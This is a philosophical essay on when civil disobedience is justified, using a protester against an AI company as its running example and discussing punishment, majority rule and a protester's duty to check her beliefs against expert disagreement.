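In *Democratic Disobedience*, Markovits (2005) gives a different account of what protesters ask the majority to repair. He begins with the worry that disobedience in a democracy carries "a taint of autocracy", since a few people seem to impose their preferences on everyone else. One reply, which he calls the liberal theory and associates with Rawls and Dworkin, is that majorities have no authority to violate fundamental rights. This explains the civil rights movement well, but it is a poor fit for protests against the Vietnam War, nuclear weapons and globalisation. Markovits says that stationing nuclear missiles in Europe may have been reckless, but that a democratic government probably had the authority to do it.

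He therefore looks for a justification within democracy. In his view, democracy is more than counting votes. People who lose a vote can still regard the result as partly their own, but only if citizens have properly engaged with one another beforehand. The arrangements that produce this engagement sometimes fail, even in a well-run country, and he calls the results *democratic deficits*. Disobedience can help correct them, and he compares it with judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws, which on one theory corrects defects in the democratic process even when nobody's rights are at stake.

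The protester's case is much easier to support if she complains that nobody has seriously discussed the danger, because the evidence for that comes from parliamentary records and newspapers. Someone who has no idea whether advanced AI is dangerous could reasonably join her. But this complaint justifies only protest that demands a debate. If the debate takes place and she loses, she needs another justification for continuing.

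### What sincerity requires

Brownlee's theory concentrates on the protester herself. As Bryan (2023), in *The Epistemic Dimensions of Civil Disobedience*, explains, Brownlee bases a moral right to civil disobedience on respect for people's capacity to form deep moral convictions. To count as conscientious, a conviction must satisfy her *communicative principle*, which has four conditions:

- *Consistency.* The protester's judgements, motives and conduct must fit together. Someone who campaigns against blood sports but regularly goes fox hunting fails this condition.
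- *Universality.* She must apply her judgement to other people in similar circumstances as well as to herself.
- *Non-evasion.* She must be willing to bear the risks of acting on her conviction, and not dodge them to protect herself.
- *Dialogue.* She must explain and defend her view, listen to criticism, and revise the view if the criticism is strong enough.

Universality is a demanding test for the woman at the AI company. If she thinks that fear of a disaster entitles her to block the company's entrance, she has to accept that people who fear the loss of new medicines could be entitled to block the entrance of her campaign's office. The dialogue test may be even harder for her to pass. If she has decided in advance that every reassurance from the company is a lie, she has made herself immune to criticism, because no test result could change her mind.

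The conditions do not require the protester to be right. According to Bryan, Brownlee asks only that a conviction meet minimal standards of intelligibility, coherence and evidence. He objects that these standards do not belong in the definition of civil disobedience, since a badly informed protester is still practising it, though perhaps without justification. Dialogue also does not guarantee that the protester will leave the decision to others. Someone could debate his fears politely for years and then turn to violence because he had convinced no one. The argument from persuasion must therefore also require that the protester not use force when persuasion fails.

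### Raising the price of a policy

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, made the most influential attempt to say when protesters may go beyond persuasion. He first presented "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest" at a 1983 conference of the German Social Democratic Party in Bonn, shortly before new American missiles arrived in Western Europe, and published it in *A Matter of Principle* (1985). Norman (1986), who replied to it in an article also called *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, says that Dworkin wanted a "working theory" based on the kinds of convictions protesters hold, so that people who disagree about the underlying issue could still agree on how to treat the protest. Dworkin distinguishes three kinds of disobedience:

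- *Integrity-based* disobedience, in which conscience forbids a person to obey. His example is a Northerner before the American Civil War who refuses to hand an escaped slave to the slave-catchers. She can't wait for the law to change, because by then she would have done the wrong she is refusing to do.
- *Justice-based* disobedience, in which a person thinks the majority is oppressing a minority. The civil rights movement is the standard example. Protesters should try ordinary politics first and consider whether breaking the law will make things worse.
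- *Policy-based* disobedience, in which a person thinks a policy is unwise or dangerous for everyone, including the majority. Dworkin puts the missile protests here.

He also distinguishes two strategies. A *persuasive* strategy makes the majority listen to arguments, in the hope that it will change its mind. A *non-persuasive* strategy burdens the majority until it gives up a policy it still wants. The burden may be the embarrassment of jailing respectable people, the expense and delay of blocked roads, or, at the extreme, fear.

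Dworkin finds persuasive strategies much easier to justify, because protesters who use them accept majority rule and ask only to be heard. He allows non-persuasive but nonviolent strategies against serious injustice, provided that ordinary politics and persuasion offer no real hope and the protest has a good chance of working without backfiring. In such cases the majority has exceeded its authority, so a minority that resists is not taking over a decision that belongs to the majority.

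Dworkin thinks it very hard to justify protests that try to change a policy by making it too burdensome to pursue. When people disagree about what is good for everybody, a democracy settles the matter by counting votes, and these protesters replace the majority's judgement with their own. He compares this to blackmail. He also doubts that the missile protests were mainly persuasive, since nuclear deterrence was a complicated subject and a blockade at a military base could not do much to explain it.

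On this view, protest against AI looks mostly policy-based, because an AI catastrophe would kill the company's executives and customers as well as the protesters. The woman may therefore sit in the lobby to be heard, but she may not make the company's work so expensive that it stops. This restriction applies however good her evidence is, because Dworkin asks what people should do given their convictions.

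A majority may not be entitled to be wrong about a danger that would also kill the people it outvoted. Suppose a ship's passengers vote to hold a course that one of them believes leads onto rocks. If the rocks are in plain view, most people would let him seize the wheel. If his only evidence is an old chart that the navigator thinks is inaccurate, he should show everyone the chart and try to persuade them. The passengers voted in both cases, so majority rule alone does not explain the difference. It depends on how good his evidence is, which Dworkin's theory leaves out.

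According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Goodin considers the distinction between justice and policy flimsy and arbitrary, and thinks protesters should pursue the common good by opposing harmful international and climate policies. AI protesters could easily describe their complaint as one about justice, because the company's owners would keep most of the profits from a risk that everyone bears, including children and foreigners who have no vote. That description is reasonable, but it helps them only if the risk is real.

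### Decisions that nobody can reverse

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas defended the missile protesters. Like Rawls, he regards civil disobedience as a symbolic appeal to the majority's reason and sense of justice. He calls it "the guardian of legitimacy" and thinks that a mature democracy should accept it as a normal part of political life. He thinks a state that treats protesters as ordinary criminals fails a test of that maturity.

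Habermas argued that people who lose a vote have reason to accept the result only under certain conditions. One is that they could win a later vote and reverse it. Future majorities cannot correct a decision whose consequences are irreversible, so he doubted that an ordinary parliamentary majority was enough to settle a security policy on which people's survival might depend.

This is a serious objection to Dworkin, and it seems even more relevant to technology that might kill everyone. But only some of the consequences are irreversible. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate these missiles in a 1987 treaty, so the decision to deploy them turned out to be reversible. A nuclear war would have been irreversible, but the disagreement was about whether the missiles made one more likely. Similarly, a company can switch off a chatbot, and only the disputed disaster would be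 permanent.

Some decisions about AI are irreversible whatever one thinks about the danger. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot make everyone delete their copies. Someone protesting against publication can point to this without relying on a forecast. Delay can have irreversible effects too, since patients may die waiting for a treatment.

Even if Habermas is right about majority rule, his argument supports a larger majority, a longer debate or a referendum. It doesn't justify letting the minority decide. Habermas defends symbolic protest, so he and Dworkin disagree less about what protesters may do than about how to classify a blockade.

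### Blockades that speak and obstruct

A blockade at the AI company's entrance draws attention to the protesters' argument and keeps engineers from their desks. In a 1976 essay that Bedau also reprints, the philosopher John Morreall argues that civil disobedience usually mixes persuasion and coercion in this way. If protesters had to avoid coercion entirely, they would rarely need to break the law, since they can reach a large audience legally. He thinks the important distinction is between forcing people to change a policy and changing their minds, so blocking a train has more in common with violent protest than with writing letters. He quotes Harry Prosch, who describes this kind of protest as "a contest of force", even if the only force is the weight of the protesters' bodies.

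Morreall concludes that some limited violence can be justified, since people already accept some coercion. One could equally conclude from this that coercive protest needs better evidence than people usually demand of it. A protester can claim a lower standard of evidence only for the persuasive part of a blockade, because only that part leaves the decision with others.

What would make protesters end a blockade is a good guide to whether they mainly want attention or control over the decision. If they plan to go home at noon whatever happens, they are disrupting the office's morning to get attention. If they will stay until the company abandons the system, they are trying to make the decision themselves. Martin Luther King's aim in Birmingham was between the two. He wanted to create a crisis that would force the city's leaders to negotiate, but they could still refuse his demands. A blockade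 that ends when the company agrees to a public meeting is coercive, but it leaves the company to decide whether to abandon the system.

The first blockade may introduce thousands of people to an argument they had never heard. By the fiftieth, most of them know the argument, and the blockade works more through delays and the policing bill than through persuasion. Singer would tell the protesters to stop at roughly this point. A blockade that could never halt the company is easier to defend as persuasion than one that could. This weakens Dworkin's objection to the missile protests, since the people sitting outside the bases could hardly have expected to keep the missiles out. They had a better chance of changing public opinion, though experiments and historical data are needed to show whether disruption does so.

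### Decisions that nobody voted on

So far the argument has assumed that a majority made the decision, as was true when the West German parliament approved the missiles in November 1983. But executives decide what a private company builds, and the public usually has no vote. A blockade of the company does not override an election, so Dworkin's complaint that protesters replace the majority's judgement with their own does not seem to apply.

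One reply is that the public can still decide, since legislators could forbid what they now allow a company to build. Singer's theory expressly covers a majority that fails to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several philosophers accept private targets for civil disobedience, including banks, health insurers and laboratories. Protesters who hold a sit-in at the company can therefore be addressing voters and legislators as much as the executives.

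The protester may answer that legislators' silence doesn't mean approval. They may not understand the technology, the company may lobby them, and it may finish the system before they complete a hearing. If so, this is the kind of failure Markovits describes, and it gives the protester a strong reason to act. The failure also makes some forms of pressure easier to defend. Boycotts and strikes raise a company's costs, and few people think that customers need proof of a catastrophe before they may stop buying something. So making a company's project more expensive is not wrong in the way that Dworkin thinks raising the cost of a democratic policy is. An unlawful blockade still burdens staff and neighbours who did not agree to it, and how much justification it needs depends largely on how heavy those burdens are.

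But the lack of a vote does not entitle protesters to make the decision. If a few executives should not settle a question that affects everyone, it is hard to see why a few saboteurs should. The executives are at least subject to courts and regulators, which saboteurs try to avoid.

The protester's best answer is that stopping the work for a while keeps the question open, since the public can permit the system next year but cannot undo a disaster. This would be a good reason for a legislature to order a pause. To justify imposing one herself, the protester would need evidence that the disaster is close, that the pause would prevent it, and that the delay would do little harm. She would also have to end the pause if the public decided against her.

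Rawls notes that people who refuse an order on grounds of conscience may have no time to make their case to the majority. Someone who expects a catastrophe within months may think she has no time for persuasion either. She might be right, but if she acts before the public can overrule her, she can no longer justify acting on weak evidence by citing its power to do so.

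## Accepting punishment

The police will probably arrest the woman who sits down in the AI company's lobby, and a court may fine or jail her. On the standard definition of civil disobedience, she should accept this. Accepting punishment might also let her act on weaker evidence than someone using defensive force needs, but that depends on what accepting it achieves.

Rawls thinks that accepting punishment shows fidelity to law, since a protester who breaks one law and lets the courts deal with her is not trying to overthrow the legal system. Martin Luther King Jr. goes further in his *Letter from a Birmingham Jail*, arguing that someone who breaks an unjust law and willingly goes to jail to rouse the community's conscience expresses "the very highest respect for law". He contrasts this with segregationists' evasion and defiance of the law, which he says would lead to anarchy.

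Other reasons concern the protester herself. Going to jail suggests that she means what she says. If she is wrong about the danger, it also seems fair that she suffer for it along with the people she inconvenienced. The prospect of punishment may make her think harder before she acts.

### Respect for law

A person's respect for the law is poor evidence that their beliefs are true. A segregationist who openly defied a court order and went quietly to jail would have met much of King's standard for civil disobedience.

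If the woman in the lobby is wrong about the danger, her respect for law could still limit the damage. If a judge orders her to stay away from the building and she obeys, her mistake disrupts the staff's work for only one morning.

Kimberley Brownlee (2016), in *The Civil Disobedience of Edward Snowden*, doubts that accepting punishment shows respect for law. A protester may go to jail because it is good strategy, and another may refuse because she opposes the punishment itself.

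### Punishment as a signal

Ten-Herng Lai's *Civil Disobedience, Costly Signals, and Leveraging Injustice* (2021) gives the most developed account of how punishment shows sincerity. Lai borrows the idea of a costly signal from biology. A gazelle that sees a cheetah may jump high in the air instead of running. The jump is a reliable sign of speed because a slow gazelle that wasted time this way would risk being caught. Similarly, anyone can sign a petition, but few people will go to jail for a cause they don't take seriously. Lai thinks jail works better than a fine because people value their freedom about equally, whatever their income, and nobody can reimburse them for losing it.

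He also thinks the signal shows that protesters are confident, as well as sincere, because they would not make the sacrifice unless they expected their case to stand up to public scrutiny. Their willingness to suffer therefore helps the public pick out the issues that deserve attention.

Going to jail shows that a protester is confident in her case, but she may be confident for bad reasons. A mistaken protester can go to jail just as easily as a correct one.

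The size of the feared disaster makes the signal even harder to interpret. Suppose the protester would accept a month in jail for a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving one life. If she cares equally about each life, she should accept it for a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10,000. If she thinks everyone alive is at risk, a chance of about one in 800 billion would be enough. Her willingness to go to jail is therefore weak evidence of how likely she thinks the disaster is, and even weaker evidence of how likely it is.

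The signal is more useful when the protester knows something that the public doesn't. If an engineer at the company claims to have seen alarming test results, people will wonder whether he is lying, and his willingness to risk prison is some evidence that he isn't. The woman in the lobby relies on published arguments. Few people suspect her of lying, and anyone can check the arguments without knowing how much punishment she would accept.

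Lai thinks it unjust to punish protesters who were right to break the law, and he cites Taiwan's High Court, which acquitted leaders of the 2014 Sunflower Movement because it found their civil disobedience justified. But if courts always did this, protesters would risk less and the signal would weaken. A protest might then become futile, and so unjustified. Oddly, it would then be permissible to punish the protest, and that would restore the signal. Lai adds that if civil disobedience stops working, covert or more forceful acts may become permissible.

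That last step is risky when the threat is disputed. A sit-in may fail because the public doubts that the protesters are serious, or because people have considered their argument and rejected it. Lai's reasoning concerns the first kind of failure, but frustrated protesters may find it hard to tell the two apart.

### Does punishment make people careful?

Let *c* be the woman's confidence that the danger is real, and *K* the punishment she expects. Suppose she will protest unless she learns that the danger isn't real. A perfect investigation would then have probability 1 − *c* of sparing her a pointless punishment, so it is worth (1 − *c*)*K* to her.

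If she expects 30 days in jail and is 50 per cent confident, investigating is worth as much to her as avoiding 15 days in jail. At 95 per cent it is worth a day and a half, and at 99 per cent about seven hours. The prospect of punishment therefore gives doubtful people a good reason to check their beliefs but gives very little reason to people who already feel certain.

Punishment also affects who protests. Suppose a hundred people have read the same reports, which support a 20 per cent probability of disaster, but their own confidence ranges from 5 to 90 per cent. If the threat of jail deters everyone below 60 per cent, all the remaining protesters are badly overconfident. The effect would be better if the most confident people had instead learned more than the rest, but punishment selects for confidence in either case. It also selects for people with little to lose, since a month in jail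 is much worse for a single parent than for a retired teacher, despite Lai's claim about the equal value of freedom.

Some protesters want to go to jail. Lai mentions that suffragettes attacked and spat at police officers to provoke arrest. For someone who expects an arrest to help her cause, punishment is partly a benefit, so it gives her less reason to check her beliefs. A rich supporter who pays the fines also reduces that reason. Jail can also make it harder to reconsider, because someone who has spent six months there for acting on a forecast has a strong motive to go on believing it.

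In the same letter, King recalls that his movement ran workshops on nonviolence before the Birmingham campaign and repeatedly asked volunteers, "Are you able to endure the ordeal of jail?" The question was a sensible way to prepare them, but it tested their courage, not their beliefs. King treated collecting the facts as a separate, earlier step.

Punishment is also a crude way to hold a protester responsible for being wrong. A court convicts her of trespass whether or not the AI system is dangerous, so she receives the same punishment if she is right. Punishing her also doesn't usually compensate the people she harmed. A fine goes to the state, and a cleaner who missed a shift because of the protest still loses the wages.

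### What protesters owe

Piero Moraro (2018), in *On (not) Accepting the Punishment for Civil Disobedience*, argues that a protester must answer to her fellow citizens but is not liable to punishment merely for breaking the law. He thinks people owe the law respect, which does not always require obedience. The state may call her to account on the community's behalf, so she has a duty to stand trial. But if her disobedience was not wrong, she has no duty to accept punishment.

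In 2020 Daniel Weltman, in *Must I Accept Prosecution for Civil Disobedience?*, replied that she doesn't even have to attend the trial, provided that she answers for her actions in some other way. He gives several reasons:

- The state may be unfit to judge. Black Lives Matter protesters who block a highway owe the community an answer, but perhaps not in a criminal court, since they accuse the state of mistreating Black defendants.
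- Owing an answer doesn't mean owing a trial. If a colleague covers Weltman's class and teaches the students nonsense, she owes him an explanation, but he can't put her before a judge and jury.
- A trial is often a poor place to explain. The lawyers argue about whether the defendant broke the law, which is usually obvious, and she may hardly speak.
- Courts don't let a defendant drop out of the case after the verdict because she thinks she has no duty to serve the sentence, so a right to avoid punishment is of little use to someone who must stand trial.

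Weltman suggests that a protester could instead publish a well-argued manifesto or give a public speech and release a recording.

His second and third reasons seem right. The first has less force against the woman in the lobby, because she is accusing a company and the court is closer to being a neutral third party, though she might also accuse the government of neglecting the danger.

The duty to answer is more relevant than punishment to whether her belief is justified, because it requires her to give reasons that other people can assess. But if she answers in a manifesto, she chooses which questions to address. A trial includes cross-examination, though usually about what happened in the lobby. A public debate with one of the company's engineers would probably test her belief better than a manifesto or a trial.

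Moraro's case against punishment also depends on whether the protester did wrong, which may depend on her evidence. Lai reports another of Moraro's arguments, that people who identify risks to society are doing their share of the work of maintaining it and so gain no unfair advantage by breaking the law. This argument fits an AI protester well if she has good grounds for her warning. Without good grounds, she is like someone who sets off a fire alarm because of a dream, and has not done her share of that work.

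According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt set out a case for punishing justified and unjustified civil disobedience alike. Officials who tried to excuse only justified acts would sometimes excuse the wrong ones, and other people might draw the wrong lesson even from correct decisions. The argument is strong when the threat is contested, since a judge would otherwise have to decide whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. It gives courts a reason to treat protesters equally, but it doesn't show that a protester who accepts her sentence needs less evidence of the threat to justify breaking the law.

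Candice Delmas rejects the requirement more broadly. According to the Crooked Timber review, she thinks the standard account turned the civil rights movement's pragmatic tactics into moral principles. People who shelter undocumented migrants, for example, can't announce it to the police without defeating the purpose. Dworkin also denies that there is a general duty to accept punishment, though he thinks accepting it is a good strategy for protesting unjust laws or unwise policies. If accepting punishment is a tactic, a protester may drop it when it doesn't help her cause, but she can't then use it to justify acting on weak evidence.

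Brownlee asks only for non-evasion, a willingness to *risk* punishment. She thinks Edward Snowden met this condition even though he fled the United States, because he revealed his identity and lost much of the life he had there. According to Brian Green, in *Conscience, Edward Snowden, and the Internet*, the Santa Clara University ethicist David DeCosse includes accepting punishment among his criteria and concludes that Snowden's leak was not civil disobedience, though he doesn't call Snowden a traitor. Whether or not the leak was civil disobedience, Snowden's flight did not make the documents weaker evidence, because journalists could check them without having to trust him.

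Brownlee also proposes a legal defence that would excuse people who had deep and sincere reasons for thinking their disobedience justified. Sincerity seems more relevant here because it affects how much to blame someone who has already acted, while whether she should act at all is a question on which evidence bears.

### Removing one feature at a time

Protesters usually combine nonviolence, openness and acceptance of punishment, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Suppose the woman changes only one feature of her sit-in.

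Suppose a protester openly attacks an employee, explains her reasons and waits for the police. Moraro (2007), in *Violent Civil Disobedience and Willingness to Accept Punishment*, argues that disobedience can include some violence and still be civil if the protester accepts punishment, but he excludes violence meant to kill or seriously injure. Even if he is right about the definition, calling an attack civil makes little difference to the evidence she needs. Her surrender may protect other people by preventing a second attack, but the public hears her reasons only after the harm is done, and her prison sentence doesn't restore the victim's health. She therefore needs almost as much justification as a secret attacker would, including good evidence that this person is liable and that nothing milder would work.

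**Harmless but covert.** She slips into the office at night and leaves unsigned leaflets on the engineers' desks. If she is wrong about the danger, the engineers throw the leaflets away. She arguably needs less evidence than she would for the sit-in, because nobody loses a morning's work. However, only she has judged the act harmless. The company may spend days finding out what else the intruder did, and she can't reassure anyone without giving herself up. If she secretly deleted a file instead, people might not know to restore it until it was too late. So she needs more evidence for a secret act that could do real harm, because secrecy makes the harm harder to foresee and repair.

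If the protester holds the sit-in and publishes her reasons under her own name, but leaves by the back door before the police arrive, the staff lose the same morning as they would if she accepted arrest. The public can still judge her argument, so for a single protest she needs about as much evidence in either case. But the cleaner will find it harder to recover her lost wages, and the protester is free to come back the next week. If she holds ten sit-ins, the staff lose ten mornings, and her evidence has to be good enough to justify all of them.

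## The duty to check one's beliefs before disobeying

The woman in the lobby can be open, peaceful and willing to go to jail without having checked whether the AI company is dangerous. Bryan asks whether failing to check can make a protest wrong. He starts with unlawful protests against Covid measures. People broke limits on gatherings, occupied the offices of media companies and refused to pay taxes. A placard in Bristol called civil disobedience "a sacred duty", and a Canadian who refused to give a coffee shop his vaccination details compared himself to Rosa Parks. Some protesters believed that the pandemic was a hoax, or that politicians and businesses were exploiting it to control everyone.

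Someone who thinks a virus is imaginary can pass the usual tests for civil disobedience by sitting down peacefully in a newsroom, explaining his reasons and accepting a fine. Most theorists judge protesters by their conduct and the justice of their cause, and pay little attention to how they formed their beliefs. Rawls requires a sincere and considered opinion, but Bryan takes this to exclude only opportunists. Bryan shares the broad view among philosophers who study political knowledge that citizens should take care over their beliefs when they vote, argue in public or protest.

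### Conviction and evidence

Brownlee requires some evidence, but only as part of what makes a belief a conviction. Bryan objects that, on this view, the man in the newsroom cannot engage in civil disobedience at all. Bryan also objects that anyone whose belief does count as a conviction gains a moral right to disobey, whatever the political context and whatever other people stand to lose, and worries that this undermines political authority.

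Another of his objections matters more for AI. If all the requirements concern conviction, a protester can meet them by examining herself. But disobedience also relies on beliefs about the world, and people can't treat all of these as matters of deep disagreement, like religion. Tests can at least partly answer whether a particular system can help someone make a biological weapon, even though two people may never agree on whether humanity ought to build machines cleverer than itself.

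### From burdens to a duty

Bryan bases the duty to check on what protesters owe the people they inconvenience. His argument has five steps:

1. Civil disobedience burdens people who did not agree to it. They may lose time, money or the use of a road.
2. A legitimate government can justify a burden, such as a tax, by pointing to the institutions that imposed it. A protester acts outside those institutions, so she can't.
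3. She therefore owes the people she burdens a justification for this particular act.
4. The justification must be one that nobody could reasonably reject. It doesn't need anyone's actual agreement, and a delayed driver may stay furious.
5. The driver could reasonably object to losing his morning over a claim that the protester never tried to verify. She must therefore take reasonable steps, before acting, to reduce the risk that she is mistaken.

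Bryan compares the duty to check one's beliefs with the duty not to do more harm than a protest needs. Even if the cause is good, a driver can complain if protesters block a second road for no reason. He can also complain if they were careless about the facts, even if they turned out to be right. A careful protester may satisfy the duty and still be wrong, because the duty concerns how she reached her belief.

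Bryan's example is Insulate Britain, a group that blocked roads between September and November 2021 to make the British government cut emissions faster. Policing the campaign cost more than £4 million. Bryan thinks that failing to cut emissions would cost far more, and that this counts in the group's favour. But the group still had to check that its cause was sound. The same applies to people who protest because they fear AI. A catastrophe would be far worse than a traffic jam, but a protester still has to check her beliefs, because that is how she finds out whether to expect a catastrophe.

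Where information is easy to get, Bryan expects protesters to:

- confirm their factual claims through reliable media, eyewitnesses or experts;
- discuss the issue with people who hold a range of views, perhaps by debating in public or questioning officials;
- find respected experts on technical subjects and trust their guidance, without ignoring dissenting experts, especially on contentious questions;
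- recognise which conclusions the evidence can and can't support.

He thinks the duty to check one's beliefs is not especially hard to meet. It becomes more demanding as the protest imposes heavier burdens. Members of a group can divide the work, with a few people studying the evidence while the rest watch how they do it and stay ready to object or leave. In a loose movement without formal procedures, each member keeps more of the responsibility.

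Dividing the work of checking a belief saves time but can make the belief look better tested than it is. If 200 people join a blockade because they trust the same two readers, only two people have checked. Bryan accepts that people sometimes reason worse together, and protest groups are particularly prone to this because people join them when they already agree.

One objection to Bryan is that the duty he proposes would suppress careless protest, which can sometimes start a useful debate. He replies that the duty excludes only claims that have had almost no scrutiny, so public debate would lose little.

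### What lightens the duty

Oppression can weaken or remove the duty to check one's beliefs. Police in Hong Kong raided independent media outlets and arrested journalists, which made it very hard for people to verify political claims. Before the American Civil War, some states banned teaching Black people to read. Bryan thinks nobody could fairly criticize people in such conditions for resisting without first consulting enough sources. Personal experience can also be enough evidence. Someone whom the police have attacked needs no outside confirmation before protesting the attack.

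Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people worried about one have to rely on arguments, tests and forecasts.

The exception for oppression is easy to abuse. A man who thinks the pandemic is a hoax will often think journalists and scientists are part of it, so he may believe he lives under the censorship that would excuse him. The exception should therefore depend on whether information really is being restricted, not on whether the disobedient person believes it is. Similarly, a protester who suspects that AI companies have bought the experts should look for scientists who publicly criticise those companies.

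Urgency can weaken the duty to check, but Bryan thinks it never removes that duty. Opponents of an unjust war may have only days to act. Edward Snowden risked detection while collecting documents, and he couldn't discuss his plan widely without giving it away, so Bryan doesn't blame him for the lack of discussion. But someone who alleges election fraud can't claim she lacked time if she could have studied the voting procedures months earlier. Bryan also denies that urgency excuses most climate protesters from checking. They say governments must act now, but they have had time to study the evidence.

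### The right to disobey

A person can have a right to do something that she shouldn't do. A citizen who votes without knowing anything about the candidates votes badly, but officials may not tear up her ballot. Similarly, a protester may have a right to disobey, which limits how the state may treat her, even if she isn't justified in disobeying.

Lefkowitz (2007) argues in *On a Moral Right to Civil Disobedience* that citizens of a liberal democracy must either obey the law or disobey it publicly. According to Pizzato (2018), in *Civil Disobedience and the Duty to Obey the Law*, the right to civil disobedience comes from the right to take part in politics. Debate has to stop at some point so that people can vote, and the losers may reasonably think that more time or money would have won the majority over. Disobedience attracts attention without much time or money, so the result depends less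 on luck.

Lefkowitz requires that the protester coerce no one, accept legal penalties, and sincerely and reasonably believe that her cause is just, though the belief may be false. He thinks an error is not a moral failing if it arises from what Rawls called the *burdens of judgment*, the limits on human reasoning that lead sensible people to different conclusions. The state may fine or jail the protester, which discourages people from disobeying over trivial matters, but it may not condemn her merely for protesting unlawfully.

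Under these conditions, the woman in the lobby could have a right to protest even if experts dispute the danger, but a blockade meant to force the company to give in would fail the condition on coercion. Pizzato also finds a gap in the argument, since showing that disobedience is useful doesn't explain why the duty to obey the law isn't a reason to reject the right.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, denied that citizens of liberal democracies have a moral right to civil disobedience. *A Right to Break the Law* (2023) defends his argument against a right to disobey to prevent serious injustice, but holds that there can be a right to disobey to expose and counterbalance failures of democracy. On this view, a protester who demands a hearing about AI has a better claim to the right than one who tries to stop work on AI.

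The philosopher Tine Hindkjaer Madsen argues that the right to civil disobedience can't depend only on the dissenter's belief that her cause is right, because any value that supports the right must also limit it. For example, if respect for autonomy protects a protester, it can't also protect her when she violates other people's autonomy.

In UA Magazine's *Civil Disobedience in Democracies* (2019), Madsen explains that citizens should normally respect the majority's decision even when it is somewhat unjust. In her theory, the majority's authority stops binding a citizen only if the decision is high-stakes and the citizen knows that it is wrong. In *Civil Disobedience, Epistocracy, and the Question of whether Superior Political Judgment Defeats Majority Authority* (2020), Madsen adds that the citizen's knowledge must be beyond reasonable dispute and that the protest must not be destabilising.

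| | What the protester needs | Can she be mistaken? | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownlee | A sincere, coherent belief with minimal support | Yes | Whether she has a right |
| Lefkowitz | A sincere and reasonable belief | Yes | Whether she has a right |
| Bryan | A belief she has checked with reasonable care | Yes | Whether she is justified |
| Madsen | Knowledge that nobody can reasonably dispute | No | Whether her act is legitimate |

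A forecast of an AI catastrophe fails Madsen's test for as long as reasonable experts dispute it. But Madsen only gives conditions under which disobedience is legitimate, so something else might also justify it. The protester might also know that a decision is wrong without knowing that it will lead to disaster. For example, it is wrong to point a revolver at someone and pull the trigger if one chamber is loaded, even though the gun probably won't fire. This argument would help the protester if everyone agreed that the company's decision risked disaster, but many of the company's defenders think it doesn't.

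### When experts disagree

Bryan's advice to trust respected experts is easiest to follow when most of them agree. Someone worried about a vaccine can find out in an afternoon what most immunologists think. But respected experts disagree about AI, so someone worried about it can easily choose the ones she already agrees with.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 20 per cent and the other half at 0.1 per cent. The average is about 10 per cent. If the woman's planned protest is justified only when the probability is at least 9 per cent, she may go ahead. But if she gives the worried experts 40 per cent of the weight, the average falls to about 8 per cent and she may not. Her decision depends on how she weighs the two groups, so she needs a reason for the weights.

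She can't settle this by pointing to how much she has read, since people who have read just as much disagree with her. But she can do several things that would make her belief more trustworthy:

- She writes down what she expects to happen, roughly when, and what would show that she was wrong.
- She reads the best sceptics in their own words, until she can explain their view in a way they would accept.
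- She finds out exactly what the experts disagree about. If they agree about what today's system can do and differ over its successors, more tests of today's system may not settle much.
- She asks whether the worried experts reached their views independently. Twenty people who signed a letter after reading the same paper may have only one argument between them.
- She considers what each side has to gain. An engineer may own shares in the company, while a critic may have a book to sell.
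- She checks the rest of her plan, including whether the protest would help, whether something milder would do, and who would bear the cost.

How long a protester should spend checking her beliefs depends partly on how much her protest would burden other people. Suppose a blockade would delay 200 people by two hours each, and 40 hours of reading would have a one-in-five chance of showing her that it was unjustified. On average, the reading would save other people 80 hours, so it is well worth doing. If she were only planning to hand out leaflets, an evening of reading might be enough.

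She should also tell people what she found. If she writes "scientists warn of extinction" in her leaflet and leaves out the scientists who disagree, she doesn't give the driver she delays the justification that Bryan thinks she owes him. In an accurate leaflet, she would say that some experts fear a catastrophe, others think it far-fetched, and the company is going ahead anyway.

### Disputed urgency

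The woman should read the sceptics even if she expects a catastrophe within six months and feels that she has no time, because the six months are part of what they dispute. If her forecast excused her from checking, people with more alarming forecasts would have less duty to check theirs, and a mistake about the date would keep her from doing the reading that could reveal it.

Bryan's treatment of climate protest suggests that urgency excuses a protester from checking her beliefs only if it actually prevents her from checking them. A protester who fears an AI catastrophe can read the main arguments on both sides in a few weeks, so even a real six-month deadline would leave her enough time.

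Sometimes both sides agree that there is a deadline. If the company announces that it will publish a model's weights on Friday, the protester may have to act before independent scientists can examine the model. The deadline excuses her for not knowing how the model would perform in their tests, but not for ignoring the general arguments about publishing weights, which she could have studied earlier. When judging whether a deadline is a good excuse, it is useful to ask whether someone who doubts the danger would agree that the deadline exists.

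She might reply that a week's reading could make her miss the only chance to prevent a disaster, which would be far worse than 400 wasted hours. But anyone who fears a large enough disaster can say this about any delay, including the hour it takes to read one critical article. When time is short, she can start with something that burdens other people little, such as a legal vigil outside the office, and keep checking while she does it. Because haste makes mistakes more likely, she has reason to choose an act that she can stop and make up for.

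### Secrecy at the companies

Bryan cites the philosopher Boyd Millar's principle that people have a duty of this kind only if one could reasonably expect them to fulfil it. So if a company keeps its test results secret, an outsider has no duty to read them, though she should still read whatever is public. Bryan thinks some kinds of oppression can cancel the duty, but ordinary commercial secrecy is not one of them, since the outsider remains free to consult other experts and question the company's claims.

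Secrecy excuses her for lacking evidence, but it isn't itself evidence. If a hospital refuses to show a family the records of an operation, nobody can blame the family for not reading them, but the refusal doesn't prove that the surgeon was careless.

A company's secrecy about its results may suggest that they are alarming. Suppose a protester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the results are alarming. She also thinks that a company would hide alarming results 90 per cent of the time and reassuring ones 60 per cent of the time, to protect trade secrets. Learning that this company has hidden its results should then raise her estimate to about 14 per cent. If companies always hid both kinds of results, her estimate should not change.

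An employee who has seen the results can check more than an outsider can, so she has a greater duty to check. Like Snowden, she may be unable to discuss a plan to leak them, but she can usually still ask colleagues what they think the results mean.

### Protesters and attackers

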